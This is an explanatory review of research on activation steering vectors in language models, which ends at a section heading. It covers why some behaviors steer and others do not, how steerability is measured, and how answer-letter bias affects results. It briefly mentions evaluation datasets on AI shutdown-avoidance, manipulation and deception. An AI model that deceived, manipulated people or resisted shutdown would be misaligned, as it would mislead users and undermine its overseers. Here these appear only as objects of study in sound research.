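# Why some language-model behaviors can be steered and others cannot

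## What steering vectors are and the explanations on offer

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations at one layer to shift the model's behavior, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers have used steering vectors to make chat models refuse more or fewer requests, flatter the user more or less, and answer more or less truthfully. Making a vector takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. But steering shifts some behaviors a good deal and others hardly at all, and for many behaviors it shifts the model's behavior the wrong way on a sizable share of inputs.

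### From activations to a vector

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an update, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it on:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

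Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Anything added to the stream stays available to every later layer, unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model that much of the steering literature uses, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

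A steering vector is one more term in this sum. Panickssery and colleagues' method for finding a useful one, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), is now standard. It starts from contrastive pairs, each made of two inputs that differ in whether they show the target behavior. One of the seven behaviors they tried it on was myopic reward, a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a typical item from the dataset. The question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the 100 dollars as choice (A) and the 10 dollars as choice (B). The positive example is this text followed by "Answer: (B", and the negative example is the same text followed by "Answer: (A".

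The experimenter runs both versions through the model, records the residual stream at the answer letter at some chosen layer, and subtracts. Doing this for $N$ questions and averaging gives the steering vector:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

In the formula, $x_i$ is the question, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the letters of the matching and non-matching answers, and $a$ is the recorded activation. The result is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, hence the name difference-of-means vector. The two examples in a pair differ by only one token, so the content of the question should cancel and the behavior should remain. If the myopic answer were always (B), though, the vector would contain the difference between B and A along with any myopia. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan,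 Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore randomizes which letter goes with the positive answer.

To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation $a$ at the same layer with $a + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A negative strength should suppress the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last one. Both use the same vector for every input, and most of the explanations below concern problems with this.

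### Measuring the effect

At test time the question ends with an open bracket and no letter. The experimenter then compares the logits of the two candidate letters:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

This measure, the logit difference, is the logit of B minus the logit of A for the question about the 10 dollars, so it is positive when the model leans towards taking the money now. Tan and colleagues compute it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, average it over the test questions at each strength, and fit a straight line through the seven points. The slope of that line is the behavior's steerability. A slope of 2 means that one more unit of steering strength raises the average logit difference by 2, while a negative slope means that increasing the strength moves the model away from the intended behavior.

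Panickssery and colleagues instead reported probabilities, which are easier to picture but a worse measure of steerability. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 lifts the probability of the positive answer from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the probability from 98.2% to 99.3%. The logit difference rises by the same amount in both cases, but on a probability scale a behavior that the model already shows would look nearly unsteerable. Some empirical evidence also supports fitting a straight line. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports roughly linear effects for strengths between −1 and 1, tapering off beyond that, and fits them with a model in which steering acts linearly on log odds. The slope is therefore a decent summary of steering at low strengths but becomes less accurate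 at high ones.

### Two questions that often run together

A single slope for a whole dataset can hide differences between questions. With least-squares fitting, the slope of the average is exactly the average of the slopes for the individual questions, so a value near zero can mean either that no questions moved or that half moved up and half moved down.

For myopic reward, the average effect of steering hides differences between questions. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of the myopic answer from 0.49 to 0.66 with a strength of 1, which suggests a moderately effective vector. Tan and colleagues measured each question separately and found that the slopes for this behavior form two clusters. In some datasets, one of the clusters lies below zero. Inputs with negative slopes are anti-steerable, meaning that adding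 the vector moves the model away from the behavior it is supposed to promote. Braun counts an input as anti-steerable if its logit difference is lower at strength 1 than without steering.

Behaviors differ in average steerability, and inputs within one behavior also differ in how steerable they are. These two kinds of variation may have different explanations. Tan and colleagues found that datasets rank similarly by average steerability in Llama 2 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. This suggests that average steerability depends more on the behavior, or on the dataset used to represent it, than on the model. The spread among inputs was less consistent between the two models, with a correlation of 0.47, so it seems to depend more on the particular model.

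Free-form generation shows a similar split. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, and had another model judge whether each answer expressed the concept and still made sense. The resulting measure is a success rate rather than a slope. Outcomes differed drastically between concepts, and less between prompts.

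### Concepts as directions

The hope that one vector could control a behavior rests on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so moving along the direction gives more or less of the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle. The weak version is safe but does not settle any particular case, since a direction for sentiment in one model is no evidence of a direction for sycophancy in another. It is also not an independent reason to expect steering to work, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability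 research, lists successful steering among the evidence for it. Failure to find a direction can also mislead, because the model may have a direction for a different but related concept. The survey gives the example of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which read a property off the activations as a weighted sum, did poorly at telling black stones from white (62 to 75% accuracy), but probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%.

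The explanations also draw on a second idea, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably tracks many more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on synthetic data and found that superposition is possible provided that few features are active at once. The features' directions then have to overlap, which causes interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its direction. Reading along $w_1$ then picks up every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_1$. Similarly, steering by adding $\lambda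 w_1$ changes the reading along $w_j$ by $\lambda\, w_1 \cdot w_j$, for every $j$. Some of this overlap may reflect relationships between features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they belong together, as with rock, paper and scissors. Steering with a vector for one member of such a group would also affect the others. Overlap need not prevent a linear probe from reading each feature, however. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold, with each still readable in this way, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

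### The candidate explanations

Tan and colleagues briefly offered the first list of explanations for behaviors that steering barely moved. The datasets might be too small or too poor, the model might not represent the behavior linearly, or the label might cover several behaviors that the model represents separately. For datasets with many anti-steerable inputs, they suspected that the vector had picked up spurious features of the prompt. They tested only this last idea and left the others to later work. A year later, Braun gave a list that starts from the geometry: adding a single vector may be too limited a function, directions may overlap with those of other concepts, inputs may need different strengths, and the representation may change with context. Both lists are conjectures, but they are useful because each explanation implies a different pattern in the data.

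Poor data is the easiest explanation to check. If there are too few pairs, or the pairs are noisy, the average is still unstable, so vectors from two random halves of the dataset would point in different directions and adding pairs would improve steering. Braun tracked how vectors converge as the number of pairs grows and chose 250 per behavior, so a shortage of pairs is unlikely to explain poor steering on datasets of 1,000 questions. Badly written or mislabeled pairs could still be the cause, because adding more of them would not help.

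A vector may also capture a surface feature, meaning some wording or format that accompanies the behavior. Steering would then depend on the format of the question. In the extreme case, where the vector encodes only "B rather than A" and the positive answer is (B) half the time, steering would make the positive answer more likely on half the inputs and less likely on the other half. The average effect would be near zero, with a wide spread. The activations do contain information that could produce such a vector. Panickssery and colleagues note that in this prompt format one can always separate the activations by answer letter, but can separate them by behavior only from about a third of the way through the layers.

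In a mixed dataset, one label covers several behaviors that the model represents separately. Myopic reward, for instance, might combine impatience about money with short-sighted planning. The difference-of-means vector would then average several directions, and the differences for individual pairs would align poorly with it. A vector from one subgroup would steer that subgroup well and the rest badly. One would expect the slopes to form two clusters, but a surface feature with two values would also produce two clusters.

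The model may represent the concept along a curve or across several directions, which is what Braun means by a limited function class. If weekdays lie on a circle, the vector that leads from Monday to Tuesday does not lead from Friday to Saturday. The right direction would then depend on where the input starts, and a probe that allows for curves or several dimensions would detect the concept better than a probe limited to one direction. Steering could still work on prompts like those the vector came from and fail on less similar ones because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a curved representation looks straight over a small enough neighborhood.

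Superposition leads directly to entanglement, in which a steering vector moves other concepts along with the target. A large enough push also takes the activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. Side effects should therefore grow with steering strength, and the text should become incoherent before the behavior has changed much. Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality drop at larger multipliers, so they limited the range they used. Entanglement mainly helps explain differences between behaviors, since some directions will have more concepts close to them than others.

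Steering may look unreliable because the strength is wrong, even if the direction is right. Too little strength leaves the output unchanged and too much breaks it. If the workable range differs between cases, any single strength will fail on many of them, and tuning it for each case should fix those failures. Fan and colleagues found that the workable range varies a great deal between concepts, and that some concepts go from no effect to incoherence within a narrow band. On multiple-choice questions, however, Tan and colleagues recomputed steerability over several ranges of strength and found the same overall trends, so a badly chosen range does not explain their unsteerable datasets. Inputs may also differ in how much of the behavior the model shows before steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that CAA adds the same amount regardless of this difference. If this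 caused the failures, an input's response to steering would depend on its unsteered score.

Context dependence means that the direction for a behavior changes with topic, style or task. A vector from one context would then transfer badly to others. Tan and colleagues found a hint of this in experiments with altered prompts. Vectors transferred better between two prompt settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both, but the correlation between the gap in behavior and the success of the transfer was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen).

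The remaining explanations concern when and where the model computes a behavior. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) argues that a concept can be present at a layer but lack output alignment, meaning that its direction does not yet point at the right output tokens. Steering would do nothing at that layer but start to work at a later one. The simplest form of this idea looks doubtful for Tan and colleagues' datasets, because when they repeated the layer search for their worst performers, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. But Billa's argument concerns single-word factual completions, where the concept and the output token are nearly the same. It may not apply to personality questions, and results on those questions may not bear on it. Alternatively, many components at different depths may each contribute a little to the behavior. Steering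 at any one layer would then have a small effect on nearly every input, and steering at several layers together would work better.

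## Measuring how steerable a behavior is before explaining it

All of these explanations assume that the behavior is actually hard to steer. Researchers agree that some behaviors are much easier to steer than others, but they disagree about which ones are hard. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what they counted as success, which steering strengths they used, and how much of the behavior the model showed before steering.

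### The spread across 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues took most of their 40 datasets from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test the character of other models. Each of these datasets has 1,000 questions about one trait, such as an interest in music, a belief in utilitarianism or a wish not to be shut down. They computed each vector on 40% of the questions, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest.

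In every dataset, the slopes for individual questions varied widely, and some were negative. The most steerable datasets had a single cluster of slopes around a high median. One of these tests whether the model would accept having its goals changed to neutral ones. Datasets with low medians more often had two clusters, and in several datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

When about half the questions are anti-steerable, the vector may be doing almost nothing or pushing hard in both directions. Even a vector unrelated to the behavior will move the two answer logits slightly, in the right direction on some questions and the wrong direction on others, so roughly half the questions will count as anti-steerable. The size of the slopes distinguishes the two cases. When Tan and colleagues compared prompt settings, they dropped cases with an average steerability below 0.25 as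 probable noise. The two clusters for myopic reward lie well away from the median, so that vector does affect the answers.

Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by how steerable they were in Llama and in Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, but it fell to 0.59 when they altered the system prompt or the user's message. They also tested Google's Gemma 2 2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found high correlations between every pair of the four. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

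A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be just as high if one model were half as steerable as the other on every dataset. Squaring the correlations suggests that one model's ranking accounts for about three fifths of the variation in the other's, and only about a third when the prompts change. All four models also answered the same questions in the same format, so a badly written dataset would steer poorly in all of them. A second dataset for the same behavior would be necessary to tell whether the behavior or the questions are at fault.

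### Larger differences between models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much less consistency. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test CAA. Two of their methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model that has just read "hot, cold; tall, short" will usually follow "big" with "small", and a vector is meant to produce the same answer without the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) on prompts with examples. A task vector is the entire residual stream at one layer of such a prompt, and it replaces the stream at that layer of the new prompt.

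Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation. They compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy, using the best layer for each combination.

| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
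|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching over the number of heads and the steering strength raised the share of combinations reaching 90% from 20% to 52%. A researcher who tried only the defaults would therefore have dismissed about a third of all combinations because of poor settings. Some of this gain may be luck, since each combination is scored on the best of many settings using only 50 test pairs. Even after the search, function vectors never reached half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of combinations, and some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and other design choices, but found no general pattern that explained which models failed.

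Their third method, DoLa, contrasts the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's to favor factual answers, rather than adding a vector. It still shows how much the measure can matter. On one score from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the original DoLa paper reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 for the first Llama 7B. Da Silva and colleagues noticed that the calculation had treated unnormalized scores as log probabilities, which can favor longer or shorter answers. After they corrected this, the score with DoLa was 0.52, and most of the other models they tried gained little or nothing.

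These findings conflict only partly with Tan and colleagues' conclusion. Tan and colleagues compared how datasets ranked by steerability across models, while Da Silva and colleagues counted how many combinations passed a threshold. Models can share a ranking but differ greatly in how many tasks pass. Da Silva and colleagues also found some consistency between tasks, since translation from English did poorly in many models. But the two studies used different vectors, tasks and models, so the results of one can't be used to correct the other's. For now, the claim that steerability is "mostly a property of the dataset" is safest when limited to the ranking of multiple-choice datasets in a few chat models.

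### Success rates in open-ended text

In the ASTEER dataset, Fan and colleagues compare steering across three models on free-form answers. For each of 150 concepts, they computed a difference-of-means vector and a probe vector (the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate positive from negative examples). Using 50 prompts, they tested the first vector at 45 strengths and the second at 18, which produced 1.4 million generations across the three models. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano labeled each generation as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the text no longer answers the prompt coherently). On a sample of 600, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

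The concepts fall into three groups of 50. Low-level concepts concern wording and format, such as emojis, uppercase or exactly three bullet points. Mid-level concepts concern tone and the structure of the answer, such as sarcasm or a clarifying question, and high-level ones are personas, topics and overall framings. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Vector | Low | Mid | High | All |
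|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference-of-means | 10 | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Probe | 7 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference-of-means | 12 | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe | 15 | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference-of-means | 9 | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 10 | 25 | 22 | 18 |

Low-level concepts did worst in every row, and mid-level concepts did slightly better than high-level ones, which fits the idea that the order is fairly stable across models. The overall rate varies from 11% to 23%, and the kind of vector that works better for Qwen works worse for Llama.

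Fan and colleagues suggest that linear steering vectors capture surface attributes less well than abstract ones, but the success criteria for the two kinds of attribute also differ. A model steered toward "exactly three bullet points" has to count, and fails if it writes four, while a model steered toward "mentions physics" only has to bring up physics somewhere in a coherent answer. Fan and colleagues deliberately kept some concepts that looked impossible to steer, and the one they name is the three bullet points. Differences in how strict the criteria are may therefore explain part of the gap between surface and abstract attributes.

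The rates are also low because they appear to pool all the strengths tried, including many that were too weak or too strong. A concept would score 20% if it worked on every prompt but at only 9 of the 45 strengths, or if it worked at every strength but on only a fifth of the prompts. Choosing a better strength would fix the first problem, but the second requires explaining why the concept works on some prompts and not others.

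### Why success rises and then falls

In Fan and colleagues' data, under-steering becomes steadily rarer as strength increases and over-steering steadily more common, so success rises to a peak and then declines. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar shape for the probability of individual tokens. They use a simplified language model that assigns a vector to each context, turns it into logits with a single matrix, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Let $M(z)$ be the average log probability of token $z$ after the positive contexts minus its average log probability after the negative ones. Under these assumptions, steering context $c$ with strength $\lambda$ gives

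$$p_\lambda(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\lambda M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\lambda M(z')}}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating shows when a token gains probability:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} \log p_\lambda(z \mid c) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\lambda(z' \mid c)\, M(z')$$

The sum on the right is the average of $M$ over the steered model's predictions. It grows with $\lambda$ because steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high $M$. A token therefore gains probability while its $M$ is above the average, peaks when the two are equal, and declines afterwards. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining, and at large strengths they take all the probability. This plausibly explains over-steering, in which the few tokens most typical of the positive examples displace the ones needed to answer the question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that tokens belonging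 to the target concept peak later than other tokens, so there is a useful range of strengths between the two sets of peaks. The strength at which each token peaks depends on $p(z \mid c)$, and hence on the input. Their experiments on eleven language models support these predictions.

The same formula implies that the logit difference cannot show the decline. For two answer tokens $y^+$ and $y^-$, the denominators cancel:

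$$\log \frac{p_\lambda(y^+ \mid c)}{p_\lambda(y^- \mid c)} = \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid c)}{p(y^- \mid c)} + \lambda\,\big[M(y^+) - M(y^-)\big]$$

This is a straight line at any strength, even when neither answer is likely and the language model would write nonsense. Tan and colleagues' measure and Fan and colleagues' can therefore give different results for the same vector without either being wrong. In the simplified model, the slope does not depend on the context, so all questions with the same positive letter would be equally steerable. Any real differences between such questions must come from something the simplified model leaves out, such as the layers between the steered one and the output.

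Steering strengths are not directly comparable across experiments. On Qwen and Gemma, Fan and colleagues needed strengths about 20 times larger for probe vectors than for difference-of-means vectors. On Llama, probe vectors needed less than one-twentieth of the strength they needed on the other two models. A result such as "no effect at strength 5" is hard to interpret without the vector's length.

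### Rankings that conflict

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviors in five categories: personality traits, misalignment behaviors such as deception, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegans, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style and format cues. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the trait, and on coherence and relevance.

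They rank the categories in two ways. In one analysis they varied the strength from 1 to 20 and looked at how high the trait score rose. Personas and format cues peaked highest, personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst. In another analysis they compared average trait scores with those of the same model when a prompt simply asked for the behavior:

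| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Personality traits now rank first, well ahead of personas. Bas and Novak infer that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot give it knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life.

The two rankings seem inconsistent if they describe the same runs. Personality traits average 90.8 across strengths, so their peak would have to be at least that high. Personas supposedly peak higher still and remain effective at greater strengths, yet they average only 67.1. The averages may come from a different choice of strengths, but the paper does not specify one. Bas and Novak revised it in January 2026 under the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which no longer contrasts traits with facts.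 The revised abstract still states that effectiveness depends heavily on the type of behavior, but it does not rank the types. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, the order of the categories is weak evidence for any explanation.

Format and style show the conflict most plainly:

| Analysis | What counts as success | Strength | Result for format and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak, peak scores | Trait score alone | Best between 1 and 20 | Among the highest |
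| Bas and Novak, single behaviors | Trait score compared with prompting | Not stated | Double spacing works, capital letters often do worse than prompting |
| Fan and colleagues | Concept present and answer coherent | Apparently pooled | Lowest of three levels |

How each study treats coherence could explain a good part of this. A judge who looks only at the trait could give full marks to an answer made up entirely of emojis, which Fan and colleagues use as an example of over-steering. Bas and Novak report that a minority of behaviors, mostly format cues, benefited from stronger steering, while coherence fell towards zero at high strengths. A format cue could then score very well on the trait at strengths where ASTEER would count mostly failures. The mix of behaviors within the category also matters, as the difference between double spacing and capital letters shows.

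No one has scored the same generations both ways, so this remains a conjecture. The two studies also used different models and produced their positive and negative examples differently. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that without a common benchmark, it is unclear how well steering methods work outside the setups of the papers that introduced them.

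### Baselines and ceilings

Another problem with Bas and Novak's averages is that they compare steering with prompting rather than with the unsteered model. Their personality traits include agreeableness and conscientiousness, which a chat model probably already shows to a large degree. If the unsteered model scored 80 for agreeableness and 5 for resembling Marie Curie, steered scores of 91 and 51 would be gains of 11 and 46 points respectively. The behavior that looked hardest to steer would have moved about four times as far. These baselines are invented, but the real ones could easily change the ranking.

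Behaviors near their ceiling look unsteerable on a probability scale. Counting how many answers change makes this problem worse and extends it to behaviors near their floor. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 2 per unit of strength on every question. At strength 1.5, it raises every logit difference by 3, but the preferred answer changes only where the difference started between −3 and 0. If a model started at 4 on most questions, or at −6, hardly any of its answers would change, even though the vector shifts the logit difference by the same amount on every question.

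Tan and colleagues largely avoid ceiling effects by using the logit difference and steering in both directions. If a model already shows a trait on nearly every question, they can still measure a slope by suppressing it. Fan and colleagues instead exclude every pair of prompt and concept in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. This prevents them from crediting steering with what the model would have done anyway, but the remaining prompts may be unusually resistant. If a model is formal on most prompts, for example, "formal tone" is tested only on those where it was informal. Da Silva and colleagues' measure can set a low bar because it divides by the accuracy with five examples. A model that gets 20% of a task right with examples needs only 18% to pass the 90% mark.

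### What to check before looking for an explanation

When steering fails, poor settings are the easiest cause to rule out. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and they acknowledge that other layers might work better for some of the categories that did badly. A sweep should cover layer and strength together for the behavior in question, since the best layer in Da Silva and colleagues' tests varied widely between models and tasks. It should also use different prompts from the final test, so that a setting that did well by chance is not mistaken for a good one. The whole curve is worth reporting, because a narrow peak and a low plateau can have the same average. When comparing vectors from different prompts, Tan and colleagues rescaled them to the same length, so that a vector would not look better just because it was longer. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors made from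 more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, so a narrow range of usable strengths may be a sign of too little data.

The unsteered score should come from the same prompts and the same judge as the steered one. If it is already high, steering with a negative strength will show whether the vector affects the behavior. The baseline also depends on the system prompt. Tan and colleagues' steerability scores under the original and altered prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama but only 0.69 for Qwen. It is therefore safer to measure under the prompt the model will have in use.

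Multiple-choice results should be checked against open-ended text. Tan and colleagues justify using multiple choice by citing earlier findings that the two formats generally agree, and that a model that picks a letter usually goes on to write a matching answer. But Braun notes that many of the successes of steering come from constrained settings like this one, and that more thorough evaluations have found clear limits. In open-ended text, the judge should score the behavior and the quality of the answer separately, because a score for the behavior alone would not show a loss of quality. In Bas and Novak's experiments, average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while average relevance was 44 with steering and around 80 with prompting.

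The results should include a slope or outcome for each input and the share of inputs that are anti-steerable. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same length shows how large the slopes get, and how many are negative, when the vector has no connection to the behavior. If the real vector's slopes are no larger, the first thing to explain is why that vector has so little effect. If they are much larger but form two clusters, the quickest next step is to sort the questions by answer letter.

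## Checking whether the vector has picked up a surface feature

A difference-of-means vector contains every average difference between the positive and negative examples. If the honest answers in a dataset are usually three sentences long and the dishonest ones are usually one, the vector will contain length as well as honesty, and steering with it may mostly produce longer answers. If the refusals are polite and the agreements are curt, a refusal vector will also contain politeness. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as likely contaminants, and warns that hidden imbalances can remain even after a researcher has deliberately balanced the examples. In multiple-choice data, the answer letter and the words Yes and No are likely contaminants.

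### How balancing removes the letter

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, one for the behavior and one for the answer letter. Choosing the answer that matches the behavior, rather than the other answer, adds 1 to the first number. Ending on B rather than A adds 3 to the second. Four contrastive pairs would then give these differences:

| Question | Positive answer | Positive minus negative |
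|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | (1, 3) |
| 2 | B | (1, 3) |
| 3 | A | (1, −3) |
| 4 | A | (1, −3) |

The average is (1, 0), so the letter component cancels out and the behavior component remains. If the positive answer were (B) in all four questions, the average would be (1, 3) and the vector would mostly represent the letter.

The letter component cancels only to the extent that the letters are balanced. If a coin flip decides the letter for each of 400 pairs, the leftover letter component has a standard deviation of 3/√400, or 0.15. This hardly matters when the behavior component is 1. But if the model barely represents the behavior, and the behavior component is only 0.1, the leftover letter component will often be larger. Splitting the letters exactly half and half avoids this problem.

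Even with an exact split, the vector may still affect the choice of letter. The behavior's direction may overlap with the letter's, as we would expect from superposition. If matching the behavior added (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), the balanced average would be (1, 0.5), and steering would slightly favor B on every question.

### A bias that survives balancing

Tan and colleagues balanced the letters, and in the datasets with Yes/No answers they balanced all four combinations of letter and word. They computed the average steerability for each combination. These averages would be the same if the vector worked equally well however the question presented the positive answer, but in many datasets they differed greatly. The dataset on accepting neutral goals (corrigible-neutral-HHH) was more steerable when the positive answer was B, while self-aware-lm, one of the datasets on self-awareness, was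 more steerable when it was A. There was no general tendency towards either letter. Steering tended to work better towards Yes than No, though this also varied between datasets.

Tan and colleagues call this a steerability bias, and it differs from the ordinary preference that many models have for one answer letter. At moderate strengths, the logit difference on question $i$ is roughly a straight line:

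$$m_i(\lambda) \approx m_i(0) + k_i\lambda$$

An ordinary preference for B changes the starting point $m_i(0)$, while a steerability bias changes the slope $k_i$. If a model leans towards B by 2 logits and has no other preference, the logit difference starts at 2 when the positive answer is B and at −2 when it is A. If both slopes are 1, steering at strength 1 moves these to 3 and −1, so the vector works equally well in both cases. If the slopes are 2 and 0, the results are 4 and −2, and the vector works only when the positive answer is B. Subtracting the model's lean towards B from its scores would correct the starting points but not the slopes.

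To see how much the bias matters, Tan and colleagues split the variance of the slopes within each dataset into the part that the letter explains, the additional part that Yes/No explains, and the remainder. They show the shares for all 40 datasets in a bar chart, without percentages. The two factors explain a large part of the variance in some datasets but leave most of it unexplained in others.

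The Yes/No result is harder to interpret than the letter result, because the statements differ in content depending on which answer matches the behavior. When the matching answer is Yes, the statement expresses the trait, and when it is No, the statement usually expresses the opposite. In an example Braun gives from a dataset on willingness to manipulate people, the statement promises to communicate "my true motives and intentions" clearly, so the matching answer is No. A vector might make a model endorse manipulation more readily than it makes the model reject honesty. This would look like a bias towards the word Yes, but the cause would be the content of the statements.

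### Inputs within a dataset, and averages between datasets

Tan and colleagues' result is good evidence about differences between inputs in the same dataset. It is much weaker evidence about why one behavior steers worse than another, because in a balanced test set the letter effect drops out of the average. Let $S_B$ and $S_A$ be the average slopes for questions with positive answer B and A. The dataset's steerability is $(S_B + S_A)/2$, while the letter explains this share of the variance:

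$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{S_B - S_A}{2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance among questions with the same letter. The two quantities can vary independently, as three invented datasets with $\sigma^2 = 1$ show:

| Dataset | Slope, B positive | Slope, A positive | Steerability | Variance explained by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 | 80% |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 3 | 80% |
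| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |

The dataset that steers worst has no letter bias. Corrigible-neutral-HHH is a real example of the reverse, since it is biased towards B and is still among the most steerable datasets. Letter bias can still make a vector less reliable. In the first dataset, most questions whose positive answer is A are anti-steerable, whereas in the second, most are not, because a stronger average effect outweighs the same letter gap.

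*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt on 36 of the datasets. Four kinds ended with the answer token, as in standard CAA. The other three omitted it and used an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or both. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet all seven kinds raised the average logit difference, none was clearly the best, and the same datasets tended to steer well or badly whichever kind was used.

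In Braun's thesis, the effects of many pairs of prompt types had correlations above 0.8 across datasets, but across individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Changing the prompt therefore changed which questions responded to steering much more than it changed which datasets did. If some datasets steered badly because the training prompt included the answer token, leaving it out should have helped those datasets in particular, and there is little sign that it did.

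This evidence has two gaps. Even with the letter left out, the activations at the last token before the answer may already encode the "B" that a model told to be myopic is about to write. Braun and colleagues also tested all seven vectors on the same multiple-choice format, so a bias in how the model turns activations into letters would have affected all of them.

A balanced surface feature can lower the agreement between pairs without making the vector any worse. In the table of four pairs above, each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the average, even though every pair contains the same behavior component and the average recovers it exactly. Braun concludes that the token bias is one case of a more general problem, that the average approximates the behavior poorly when the differences for individual pairs point in different directions. The letter is a poor example of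 this problem, though the conclusion may be true of the datasets as a whole.

### In the vector or in the layers after it

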